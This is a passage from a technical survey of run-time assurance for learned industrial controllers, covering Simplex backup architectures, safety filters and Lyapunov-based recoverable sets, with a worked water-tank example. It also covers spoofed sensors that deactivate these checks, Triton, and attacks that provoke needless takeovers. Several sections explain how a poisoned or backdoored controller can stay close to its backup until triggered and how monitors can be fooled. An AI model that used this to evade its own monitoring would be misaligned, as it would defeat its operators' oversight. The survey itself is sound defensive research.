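where $C$ is the program's complexity, $E$ the effort spent on it and $k$ a constant. Suppose one team with the whole budget would reach a reliability of 90 percent. Three teams with a third of the budget each would reach only 73 percent, and a majority vote among their programs would raise that to 82 percent, even if their errors were independent.

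Sha's alternative, the Simplex architecture, concentrates the effort on a small part of the system. An advanced controller that nobody can fully verify runs the plant most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simple, verified backup before the advanced controller can cause harm. The two controllers can give different outputs for the same reading, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. Foo cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated primary flight controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747.

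Sha and colleagues built a version with three computers. One commands the plant while the other two monitor whether the plant still meets its requirements. If they detect a violation, they replace the first computer within two sampling periods. The design tolerates any number of errors in the advanced program, and even a malicious program that is confined to one computer. This covers a controller with a backdoor but not a falsified sensor that all three computers read. The team also invited audiences to insert bugs into the software that balanced an inverted pendulum, to show that the bugs could not make the control worse.

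*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) still presented the design as a way to change software safely in a running system. The design suits learned controllers because the decision module does not depend on how the advanced controller computes its commands.

### The states from which the backup can recover

The decision module must switch to the backup controller before the plant reaches a safety limit, while the backup can still keep the plant within its limits. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

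The recoverable set contains all the states from which the backup can do this. If $f$ is the plant model, $\beta$ the backup's rule and $\mathcal{U}$ the set of unsafe states, the recoverable set $\mathcal{R}$ is the largest set for which

$$x \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \beta(x)) \in \mathcal{R}, \qquad \mathcal{R} \cap \mathcal{U} = \emptyset.$$

Once the plant is in $\mathcal{R}$, the backup keeps it there. The decision module therefore allows the advanced controller's command $u$ only if the next state, $f(x,u)$, is also in $\mathcal{R}$.

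For a linear plant, engineers can find a large part of this set with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step. If the backup's rule is $u = K_b x$, the plant follows $x_{k+1} = (A+BK_b)x_k$. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix $P$ that satisfies

$$(A+BK_b)^{\top}P(A+BK_b) - P \prec 0,$$

where the sign means that the left side is negative definite. Then $V(x) = x^{\top}Px$ falls at every step until the plant reaches its target. A plant that starts with $V(x) \leq c$ can never leave the region where this holds, which is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid if there are more than two state variables.

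The engineer then makes the ellipsoid as large as the safety limits allow. If each limit has the form $a_i^{\top}x \leq 1$, the largest value of $a_i^{\top}x$ in the ellipsoid is $\sqrt{c\,a_i^{\top}P^{-1}a_i}$, so the largest permissible $c$ is

$$c = \min_i \frac{1}{a_i^{\top}P^{-1}a_i}.$$

Suppose the water tank has an adjustable valve, and that each command takes effect six minutes after the controller sends it. Let $x_1$ be the level's distance from 650 millimetres, the middle of the safe band, and $x_2$ the rise that the previous command has already fixed for the next six minutes. A new command $u$ sets the rise for the six minutes after that:

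$$x_1^{+} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2^{+} = u.$$

The backup uses $u = -0.25x_1$, which moves the water back by a quarter of its present distance from the middle. A suitable Lyapunov function is

$$V = x_1^2 + 1.6x_1x_2 + 4x_2^2,$$

because under the backup it falls by $0.15x_1^2 + 3x_2^2$ at each step. The alarm limits of 500 and 800 millimetres require $x_1$ to stay between −150 and 150, which gives $c = 18{,}900$.

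Suppose the level is 700 millimetres and will rise by 30 in the next six minutes, so $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 30$. The learned controller proposes a further rise of 80 millimetres. The next state would be $(80, 80)$, where $V$ is 42,240, far above 18,900. The decision module rejects the command and the backup sends −12.5 instead. The level peaks at 730 millimetres and then falls, whereas the learned controller's command would have raised it to 810 after twelve minutes.

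| Proposed rise (mm) | $V$ at the next state | Decision | Highest level if the backup takes over one step later (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17,920 | allow | 770 |
| 50 | 22,800 | switch | 780 |
| 80 | 42,240 | switch | 810 |

The middle row shows the drawback of using an ellipse. A rise of 50 millimetres would have been harmless because the next state is inside the true recoverable set, but that state is outside the ellipse. In a worked example by Hobbs and colleagues with a different linear plant, the ellipse covers about 69 percent of the states within the limits. They note that exact safe sets become very hard to calculate for complex plants with many variables.

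An inaccurate model is more dangerous than a cautious ellipse. Foo notes that chemical plants typically have no precise model, so engineers may have to establish the recoverable set by experiment. A fault can also change the plant after the set has been calculated. A leak or a jammed valve in the tank, for example, would make the equations above wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that the original Simplex design may fail after such a fault, and propose a version that handles physical and software failures together. Adhikary and Dey (2026) point out in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing backups also set no deadline for bringing the plant back on course.

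### Retraining the learned controller after a takeover

In early Simplex systems, a rejected advanced controller stayed off until someone switched it on again. The plant was safe but lost the better performance that had justified using that controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, proposed retraining the rejected controller while the backup ran the plant, then switching back to the retrained controller.

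While the backup runs the plant, the neural network keeps calculating commands, which the plant does not execute. For each command, a simulation predicts what the plant would have done in the next time step. The training program heavily penalizes the network if the command would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set, and otherwise rewards it for good performance. The decision module returns control to the network once a simulation shows that the retrained network would not trigger another takeover for some time, or once the plant is far enough inside the set. This rule is stricter than the takeover rule so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

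Phan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among obstacles. The backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, and the rule adds a safety distance of 0.21 metres. The decision module therefore takes over if a command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle at full speed.

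The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, for about 71,000 time steps in total, and each step provided one retraining update. The researchers then tested the network without the backup at several stages of retraining, from the same 1,000 starting points each time.

| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Original network | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
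| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These updates, which focused on situations where the network had gone wrong, helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training. But with eight failures in 1,000 runs, the rover still needs its backup.

Their other main test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Insulin can't be removed once it is given, so the backup can only turn off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. From each of 1,000 separate starting points, the original network reached an unrecoverable state and the retrained one did not.

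A controller trained behind a safety filter may come to depend on the filter. In a pole-balancing test, Phan and colleagues trained some networks only on commands that the backup had corrected, and all 1,000 test runs of these networks ended in an unrecoverable command. Networks that had been penalised for their own bad commands produced no unrecoverable commands. Retraining cannot remove a backdoor that has stayed dormant, because there is no bad command to penalise.

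Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied the method to electricity supply. Their learned controller regulates the voltage from solar panels in a simulated microgrid, a small local grid that can run on its own. Instead of the ellipse, they use a barrier certificate, a function $h(x)$ that is negative in every unsafe state and that the backup can keep from becoming negative. If $\hat{h}(x,u)$ is the estimated value of $h$ after the next command and $\lambda(u)$ the largest possible error in that estimate, the backup takes over when

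$$\hat{h}(x,u) - \lambda(u) \leq 0.$$

It also takes over if the plant is so close to the edge of its operating range that the error bound may not hold.

To test the timing, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a program that kept raising the voltage toward the limit, 3 percent above the target of 0.48 kilovolts. In 100 runs, the backup took over after an average of 127.4 time steps, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. The switch was not overly cautious, but it left a margin of only about nine milliseconds. The neural network ran on a computer off campus, so network delays made its commands arrive one step late, which used up some of the available time.

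The learned controller performed better than the backup when nothing went wrong. With only the solar panels connected, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds, compared with 102.3 for the backup. Damare and colleagues also searched for small changes to the network's input that would cause an unrecoverable command. At most 0.008 percent of attempts succeeded, and they report that the decision module switched to the backup in time to keep the voltage safe. Their proof assumes that the decision module receives the true state, even if the neural network does not.

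### Checking a plan instead of verifying the backup

Proving that a backup is safe can be harder than building it, particularly for a nonlinear plant. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the proof is unnecessary if the decision module checks a complete plan at every step.

The plan consists of the learned controller's proposed command followed by the commands that the backup would give. The decision module runs the physical model forward and accepts the plan only if the plant stays within its limits at every step and can then stay safe indefinitely by repeating the last command. If the plan passes, the module sends the plan's first command to the plant and stores the rest. If the next plan fails or the calculation takes too long, the module continues with the stored commands.

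For the tank, a plan could be the learned controller's command followed by one that holds the level constant. If the level is 700 millimetres and a rise of 30 is already fixed, a proposed rise of 50 takes the level to 730 and then 780, where it stays. The module accepts this plan, although the ellipse test rejected the same command. A proposed rise of 80 would take the level to 810 millimetres, so the module rejects it and continues with the previous plan.

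Mehmood and colleagues proved by induction that the plant stays safe however bad both controllers are. The plant starts with a safe stored plan, and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, so a safe plan is always available. The proof requires a correct decision module and an accurate model. If the module must allow for disturbances, it has to calculate every state the plant might reach instead of simulating a single path.

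The method was tested in simulations in which both controllers sometimes failed. Twelve robots had to cross a circle while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots came no closer than 1.724 units. In a seven-robot example, a calculation that allowed for uncertain positions and speeds took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop.

In a second simulation, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions, intended for two aircraft. With three aircraft, these networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot standard for a near collision. With the plan check and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest any two came was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone failed again, while the plan check kept every pair at least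 1,500.5 feet apart.

Adding the check can also lead to smaller detours than using the networks alone. With four aircraft, the networks alone ordered wide detours that kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. With the plan check, the aircraft passed 1,600 feet apart and stayed closer to their direct routes.

Unlike an ordinary backup controller, a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it does not respond if the plant departs from the prediction, and the possible error grows with each step. An unexpected leak would go uncorrected until the module accepted a new plan. The approach therefore works best if the plant can reach a safe resting state quickly, as the tank does when its valve closes and its pump stops.

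In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues tested a related check on a physical one-tenth-scale car. Their program calculates boxes that contain every position the car could reach if it kept its current command, and a safety controller takes over if a box touches an obstacle. The boxes are too large at first and shrink with more computing time, so an early answer errs on the side of caution. The learned controller regains control only after 25 control periods (1.25 seconds) of safe behaviour.

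### Switching, correcting and comparing

Engineers call this wider family of methods run-time assurance. One example, an automatic system on the F-16, is already in service and treats the human pilot as the unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

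That system switches control completely. An alternative is to change the learned controller's command as little as possible. In simplified form, if $u_{\text{des}}$ is the desired command and $\mathcal{S}$ a set of states that some controller can keep safe, the filter solves

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that } f(x,u) \in \mathcal{S}.$$

When the learned controller proposes a rise of 80 millimetres in the tank example, this filter reduces it to 42, the largest rise that stays inside the ellipse. Switching would have replaced it with a fall of 12.5. Hobbs and colleagues point out that abrupt switching can wear out actuators, a problem that small corrections avoid. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and Mehmood and colleagues warn that it may fail to find a solution at some step.

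Correcting a faulty or malicious controller's commands also leaves it in control within the limits the filter allows. If a poisoned controller always proposed the largest possible rise, the filter would let the water climb to about 787 millimetres and hold it there, just below the alarm limit. A backup that took over and kept control would return the level to 650 millimetres. Operators who use a filter therefore need a rule for disconnecting a controller that needs constant correction.

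Engineers can also run the backup in parallel and only compare its output with the learned controller's. Sha and colleagues did this before replacing a control program. They fed live data to the new program while the old one still ran the plant, and switched over after the new program's output had settled. They also suggested that the correlation between two controllers' outputs could help diagnose faults, especially far from the set point, where all reasonable controllers push hard in the same direction.

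The two controllers can disagree when neither is faulty. At 700 millimetres, the tank's backup proposes a fall of 12.5. A learned controller might propose a rise of 40 because it predicts high demand in the next hour, and the ellipse test allows that command. If engineers treated every such difference as a fault, they would lose the advantage of the learned controller. A difference is better evidence of a problem if it is unusual for the current conditions, or if the physical model predicts that one of the commands will break a safety limit.

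Agreement between the two controllers also does not prove that the plant is safe. If an attacker makes a level of 780 millimetres look like 550, both controllers will try to add water. Two programs built from the same false log can share an error. A poisoned controller can stay close to the backup's output until its trigger appears, so a long record of agreement does not rule out a backdoor. Comparing outputs is most useful for finding software errors and changes in the learned controller, because the backup does not share them.

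### Data-centre cooling and a distillation column

In 2016, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind introduced a program that recommended cooling settings to data-centre operators. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), a company blog post, they announced that a newer program was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the program chooses the one that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints.

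According to the companies, the program discards any action in which it has low confidence. It runs in the cloud and checks its choice against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's local control system then checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators can end AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to the site's ordinary rules. The local check still works if an attacker has taken over the cloud program, but it cannot detect a harmful command that lies within the limits.

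Google and DeepMind said the energy savings grew from about 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. Their later tests in other companies' buildings, run with the building systems company Trane, produced smaller savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9 and 13 percent at two sites and names constraint satisfaction as one of the main challenges.

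The blog post describes limits and a fallback but does not define a recoverable set. The Darmstadt factory's heating network also relies on fixed limits. Such limits are adequate if they leave enough margin for the fallback to act. Cooling water and heat stores change temperature slowly, so an engineer can allow a generous margin more easily than in the microgrid, where the backup had nine milliseconds.

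A chemical plant in Japan has used a reinforcement learning program to control a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by their boiling points. The automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR announced in March 2022 that the program had controlled the column for 35 days. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and maintain product quality while using as much waste heat as possible. The companies said conventional automatic control could not do this, so operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand.

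In March 2023, Yokogawa and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, announced they had formally adopted the program. They said it had worked in both summer and winter, used about 40 percent less steam than manual control, and remained usable without being replaced after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. This is better evidence of reliability than the 35-day trial, because equipment changes are a common reason for learned controllers to fail. The announcements include no tests with falsified readings.

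## Backup controllers when the sensors lie, 2013 to 2026

The safety proofs for backup controllers assume the decision module receives the plant's true state. In practice it receives only sensor readings, often the same ones the learned controller uses. An attacker who falsifies those readings can therefore feed false data to both controllers and the decision module at once.

### One false reading misleads both controllers

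Suppose the tank's level sensor reports 650 millimetres when the water is actually at 850, which is 50 millimetres above the upper alarm limit. An attacker who keeps the residual just below the mass-balance threshold needs 51 minutes to create this 200-millimetre error. After that, a constant offset satisfies the mass balance indefinitely.

The decision module from the previous section accepts a command only if the Lyapunov function $V$ is at most 18,900 at the next state. When the water level is steady, the false reading changes the module's calculation as follows.

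| | Calculated from the reported 650 mm | Calculated from the true 850 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of $V$ | 0 | 40,000 |
| Largest rise the module accepts | 68 mm | none |
| Backup's command | hold the level | lower it by 50 mm |

The module would let the learned controller add up to 68 millimetres to a tank that is already too full. Switching to the backup would not help, because it would hold the water at 850 millimetres. The offset effectively raises the whole safe region by 200 millimetres, so the true level could reach 1,000 without the backup taking over. With an offset of 300, it could reach 1,100, the level at which the SWaT tank overflowed.

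In *Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters*, Arnström and Teixeira (2024) studied the same failure in filters that correct a learned controller's commands as little as possible. They call a filter deactivated if the estimated state makes it accept a command that is unsafe in the true state. In a three-second simulation of a moving object, false readings below the alarm threshold kept the estimated position within the limit while the object itself crossed that limit. Random errors of the same size did not deactivate the filter, so the direction of the errors mattered more than their size.

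This suggested a second detector, which measures whether the residuals keep pushing the estimate towards the middle of the safe region. It would have detected the attack after about 0.2 seconds, although the simulated attacker did not try to evade it.

Deactivating the filter does no damage until a controller outputs an unsafe command. Arnström and Teixeira therefore describe it as the first step of a two-part attack. The second step could be a backdoor that makes the learned controller output such a command.

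### Wider safety margins

Some safety filters already allow for errors in the estimated state by keeping a margin between the plant and its limits equal to the largest error that ordinary noise and disturbances can cause. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, calculated how much larger the error can become if an attacker falsifies every sensor but keeps the residual below the threshold.

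If disturbances never exceed $\varepsilon$ and the threshold is $\nu$, the two bounds are

$$e_{\text{normal}} \leq G_0\,\varepsilon, \qquad e_{\text{attack}} \leq G_1\,\varepsilon + G_2\,\nu.$$

$G_0$ measures how strongly disturbances affect the estimate when true readings keep correcting it, and $G_1$ measures the same effect without those corrections. $G_2$ measures the effect of the false residuals. In the paper's example, the normal bound is $2.44 \times 0.5 = 1.22$. Under attack it is $9.97 \times 0.5 + 8.36 \times 1.72$, or about 19.4.

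A filter with the smaller margin let the attacker drive the simulated plant into an unsafe state. The larger margin kept the plant safe, but it is almost sixteen times as wide, and most plants could not do useful work that far from their limits.

Lowering the threshold reduces the second term but causes more false alarms. In many of 1,000 randomly generated systems, the researchers could lower it by a quarter with little increase in false alarms. In their main example, however, even a threshold of zero would still leave a bound of about 5, because the attacker has cut off the true readings. Engineers can also design the estimator to rely less on its sensors, which limits the attacker's influence but makes the estimate less accurate in normal operation.

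These measures give a finite bound only if the plant settles by itself after a disturbance. The tank does not settle, because its water stays at whatever level it reaches, so no margin is wide enough. Stafström and colleagues suggest first stabilising such a plant with a local controller that works from the true state. A mechanical float valve that gradually closes as the water rises would do this for the tank.

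### Separate instruments and hard-wired trips

A more direct remedy is to give the decision module and the backup their own level sensor on a separate cable. If that sensor reads 850 millimetres, the module rejects any command to add water and the backup lowers the level.

The simplest protection of this kind uses no software. A float switch at 800 millimetres can cut power to an inlet valve that springs shut when it loses power. An intruder on the control network cannot change the switch's height, and the switch works the same way whether a spoofed reading, a poisoned controller or a programming error caused the high level.

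The plant has to pay for the extra instrument and its wiring, and staff must test it regularly because a stuck float may go unnoticed until the tank overfills. A hard-wired trip also enforces only the limits engineers built into it. The float switch can stop the tank from filling, but it cannot run the process or prevent the pump from emptying the tank.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out how many independent measurements a decision module needs in a mobile phone network where a learned program distributes traffic among radio cells. Many of the measurements come from customers' phones, which an attacker can own cheaply, while others come from counters inside the base station.

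Let $H$ pick out the quantities that the safety limits concern, such as the tank's level. A module that intervenes only when the plant leaves its permitted region can guarantee safety against $q$ false measurements if and only if, for every set $\Gamma$ of $2q$ measurements,

$$\mathcal{N}(A, C_{\Gamma^c}) \subseteq \ker H.$$

The left side contains all changes of state that cannot be detected from the measurements outside $\Gamma$, and the right side contains all changes that do not affect safety. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in the limit on correcting false sensors. But this condition is easier to meet, because the module does not have to reconstruct the whole state. The proof assumes that readings are noise-free and that the learned controller could drive the plant in any undetectable direction.

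In a simulated ring of six cells with eight measurements, the module could tolerate one false measurement if each cell had its own safety limit, and three if the limit applied only to total traffic.

Protected measurements had a more abrupt effect. With two protected counters, the module still tolerated only one false measurement from the phones. With three, it could determine the state from the protected counters alone, so all six phone measurements could be false. For the tank, one protected level sensor is enough to determine the state. In the ring, two counters in neighbouring cells gave more protection than two on opposite sides.

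### Commands that suit every plausible state

If operators have several sensors but do not know which ones are protected, a safety filter can look for a command that is safe whichever readings are false. Suppose the tank has two level sensors, one reading 650 millimetres and the other 850, and at most one is wrong. Lowering the water by 100 millimetres brings the true level to either 550 or 750, both within the limits.

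This stops working once the readings differ by more than 300 millimetres, the full width of the safe band, because any command that brings one possible level within the limits leaves the other outside.

*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) developed the method for drones. If at most $s$ of $p$ sensors are false, the program finds the plausible states, which are those that fit the recent readings of at least one group of $p-s$ sensors, allowing for noise. Like the filters in the previous section, it then changes the proposed command as little as possible, but the resulting command has to be safe for every plausible state.

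The guarantee assumes that each group of sensors is enough to determine the state and that a safe command always exists. The second assumption is hard to check in advance, so the drone stops moving if the filter finds no safe command. A plant needs a similar resting state. The number of groups also grows quickly as sensors are added.

In flight tests, the drone had to stay inside a square. An ordinary safety filter let it leave when the researchers froze, scaled or shifted one of its position readings. The new filter brought it back in all three cases. However, the researchers created the drone's two sets of readings by duplicating one signal, then falsified one copy. The test therefore did not include the small disagreements between real sensors, which enlarge the set of plausible states.

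*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) exactly describes the plausible states of linear plants and gives a control method that remains safe even if the estimation error is unbounded. *GUARDIAN* (2026) addresses attacks on perception models. It also relies on finding one control direction that is safe for a whole set of possible states. Engineers can check one of its two main assumptions in advance but must check the other while the system runs.

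### Running on predictions after an alarm

After an alarm, the backup may have no reading it can use. It can still control the plant for a while from the physical model. Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, extend a method that periodically saves the estimated state in secure memory, along with all later commands. For a linear plant, if the last trustworthy estimate $\bar{x}$ is $N$ steps old, the present state is approximately

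$$\hat{x}_k = A^N\bar{x}_{k-N} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}A^{i-1}Bu_{k-i}.$$

If the detector can identify the false sensors, the program replaces only the parts of the estimate that depend on them.

Since no measurement corrects the prediction, its errors accumulate. In the tank, where $A = 1$, a constant flow error adds the same amount $\delta$ at each step, so an initial error $e_0$ becomes

$$e_N = e_0 + N\delta.$$

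If the model's net inflow is wrong by 0.05 cubic metres per hour, the true level in a tank with a floor area of 1.5 square metres drifts from the prediction by 33 millimetres per hour. A backup controller that aims for 650 millimetres has a margin of 150 millimetres on either side, and the error uses up that margin in four and a half hours.

Less time may remain when the alarm sounds, because the saved estimate has to predate the attack. An estimate saved during the attack would contain the false level. If the attack went unnoticed for an hour, the prediction has already run for that hour without reliable corrections, which leaves three and a half hours.

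The time available varies widely between plants. If $A = 0.9$, the effect of a constant error levels off at ten times the error added each step, whereas if $A = 1.1$, an initial error grows more than tenfold in 25 steps. The prediction also fails if the attacker stops a valve from carrying out its commands.

Sridhar and colleagues derive a limit on how long a plant can run this way and stop using the predictions when that time is up. They mainly had short disruptions in mind, such as the loss of satellite positioning in a tunnel. On a simulated ground robot, their method gave better estimates than a Kalman filter that kept using the faulty readings.

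Keeping some sensors in use would slow the growth of the error. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) notes that model-based recovery becomes less accurate when an attacker falsifies several sensors at once. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes estimating the probability that each sensor is compromised and disabling only the suspicious ones. If the diagnosis is wrong, the controller would discard a true reading and keep a false one.

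Researchers have studied recovery much less than detection. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed major conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023 and found only 30 relevant papers. *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues, 2024) adds that most responses to attacks are either manual or fixed in advance.

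### Protecting the checks from the controller's computer

An attacker who takes over the controller's computer may be able to disable a decision module that runs on it. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) addressed this in *S3A* with the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which they presented at a conference in 2013. The architecture puts the decision module and the backup controller on a separate trusted chip. The chip also monitors the main computer for signs of altered software, such as an unusual running time.

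Control programs are usually simple and take almost the same time in every cycle, so extra instructions cause a noticeable delay. The researchers tested the idea on a motorised cart that balances a rod. The control program normally took 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds, and the chip accepted times from 4.6 to 5.7, so it could switch to the backup within 5.7 microseconds. A version that monitored only the rod and the cart needed five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to detect an intruder trying to topple the rod.

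An intruder with full control of the main computer would have to imitate the normal timing, and the chip would still check the rod's movement. But timing checks detect only changes in how a program runs. A typical neural network performs the same operations whether or not an attacker has poisoned its weights, so its timing would look normal.

The sensors connect to the chip first, so the main computer cannot alter the readings that the decision module uses. This wiring does not help if an attacker falsifies a signal before it reaches the chip. Mohan and colleagues also warn that the module can prevent only the unsafe states that engineers have specified. For example, Stuxnet damaged motors by alternating between very high and very low speeds, and a module with no rule against this would allow it.

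A separate chip may be unnecessary if the controller's processor has a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other programs on the processor cannot read or change. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025), in *CyFence*, put their check in such an area. It stores the controller's settings and receives the sensor data before the controller does. It then tests whether the controlled quantity is approaching its set point as expected, using limits that narrow with time:

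$$\text{set point} \pm e^{-\omega\xi t}.$$

Here $\omega$ and $\xi$ describe how quickly and smoothly the control loop should settle. If the quantity leaves the limits, or the controller misses a deadline, a recovery procedure starts.

The test case was a car's anti-lock brakes, whose controller has to finish each cycle within 5 milliseconds. On a microcontroller, the check added 502 microseconds, about a tenth of the available time, when it calculated the limits each time. Looking them up in a stored table reduced this to 27 microseconds. In a braking simulation, the car normally needed 62.9 metres to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second. An attack on the controller's set point increased this to 90.7 metres. CyFence detected the attack after 0.18 seconds and switched to an unaltered controller, which reduced the distance to 63.9 metres.

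Longari and colleagues assume that sensor data arriving over the network is genuine. In the tank, their check could detect an attacker who changes the set point from 650 to 850 millimetres, but not one who makes the sensor read 650 while the water is at 850.

### Triton and the meaning of independence

In 2017, attackers used malware now called Triton against a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety instrumented system, which consisted of Schneider Electric Triconex controllers.

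The security firm FireEye, which investigated the attack, reported in December 2017 that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation for the safety system and used it to try to reprogram the safety controllers. Some controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down, which led its owner to investigate. The controllers have a physical key switch that can block reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes.

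The plant's safety controllers were separate devices, but the attackers could reach them through the computer that engineers used to maintain them. A backup is therefore independent only if an attacker cannot reach its program, settings or maintenance tools through the main controller's network. If the tank's second level sensor feeds a programmable backup, an attacker who can reprogram that backup does not need to falsify the sensor. The float switch is not vulnerable to reprogramming because it has no program.

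Mohan and colleagues had already advised against letting anyone reprogram their trusted chip while the system runs, and suggested using a chip whose logic is permanent. Permanent logic blocks the method the Triton attackers used, but engineers then have to replace the chip to correct a mistake in it.

### Takeovers that the attacker provokes

The Triton attackers stopped production even though the safety controllers ended in a safe state. An attacker who only wants to stop production can try to cause such shutdowns. In the tank, the attacker could report a false high level instead of hiding a real one. If the water is at 650 millimetres and the sensor reads 850, the decision module switches to the backup controller unnecessarily.

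The takeover can also create a danger if the backup uses the same false sensor. The backup then lowers the water until the reading reaches 650 millimetres, which puts the true level at 450 millimetres, below the lower alarm limit.

Al-Eryani shows that a decision module can avoid missing a real danger by taking over whenever any plausible state lies outside its trigger limit. This protects the plant as long as the true state is among the plausible ones, but uncertainty about the state then causes needless takeovers. Suppose the learned controller may run while the safety quantity is at most $\tau_0$, and the module takes over at $\tau$. To rule out needless takeovers, the measurements must satisfy

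$$\frac{2\bar{v}}{\gamma} \leq \tau-\tau_0,$$

where $\bar{v}$ is the largest possible noise and $\gamma$ measures how clearly the remaining sensors show a change in the safety quantity after the removal of any $2q$ of them. The left side is the greatest possible difference between two plausible values. If the learned controller may fill the tank to 750 millimetres and the backup takes over at 780, the plausible levels must be no more than 30 millimetres apart.

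In a simulation with a safety limit of 1, a module that accepted the plausible state most favourable to the attacker never switched to the backup controller, and the deviation reached 52.9. A module that switched as soon as the readings became ambiguous did so at step 5, and the deviation peaked at 0.23. The module that checked all plausible states switched at step 13 and kept the deviation to 0.58. This let the learned controller run for longer, but an attacker who can drive the plant to the trigger limit can still force a switch to the backup at any time.

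Voting among separate instruments can prevent some of these takeovers. The table shows what an attacker can do to the tank's high-level trip by falsifying the signal from one float switch.

| Switches needed to stop the inflow | Can the attacker prevent a necessary stop? | Can the attacker cause a needless stop? |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | yes | yes |
| Either of two | no | yes |
| Both of two | yes | no |
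| Any two of three | no | no |

The two-out-of-three rule needs three trip switches instead of one, and it fails if the attacker can reach two of them by the same route.

The harm from a provoked takeover also depends on the backup. The plant loses only the learned controller's extra efficiency if the backup can keep the process running, but if the backup shuts the process down, a single false reading may stop production for hours. Returning to the learned controller automatically shortens the interruption but lets the attacker switch the plant back and forth, which can wear out its valves. Operators can prevent this by requiring someone to check the readings against an independent gauge before the learned controller resumes, but the plant then runs on the backup for longer after every false alarm.

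## Detectors and digital twins learned from plant data, 2017 to 2026

The physical checks and backup controllers in the earlier sections depend on equations that engineers write for each plant. The example tank needs only a mass balance and two flow rates, but a whole water works has filters, chemical dosing and many pumps that affect one another. *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System* (2017) calls modelling a major obstacle to analysing such systems. Equations also go out of date as equipment ages. In the tank example, the valve passed 1.8 cubic metres per hour when the model still used 2.5.

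Researchers therefore began to train models on the readings that plants already store in their historians. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) notes that this requires no understanding of the plant's complexities. The study compared two detectors on logs from SWaT. One was an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier time steps. The other was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal records and treats anything outside it as an anomaly.

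Learning a complete model of a plant is still hard. According to *Toward 'verifying' a Water Treatment System*, researchers had tried existing methods only on a few small benchmark systems, and applying them to SWaT was "far from trivial." A detector doesn't need a complete model, because it only has to recognise normal readings.

Learned models go out of date too. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a comparison of two data sets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The plant had drifted so much between recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer. Retraining on recent readings is easier than rewriting a physical model's equations, but it gives an attacker regular opportunities to influence the detector.

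### How a reconstruction detector works

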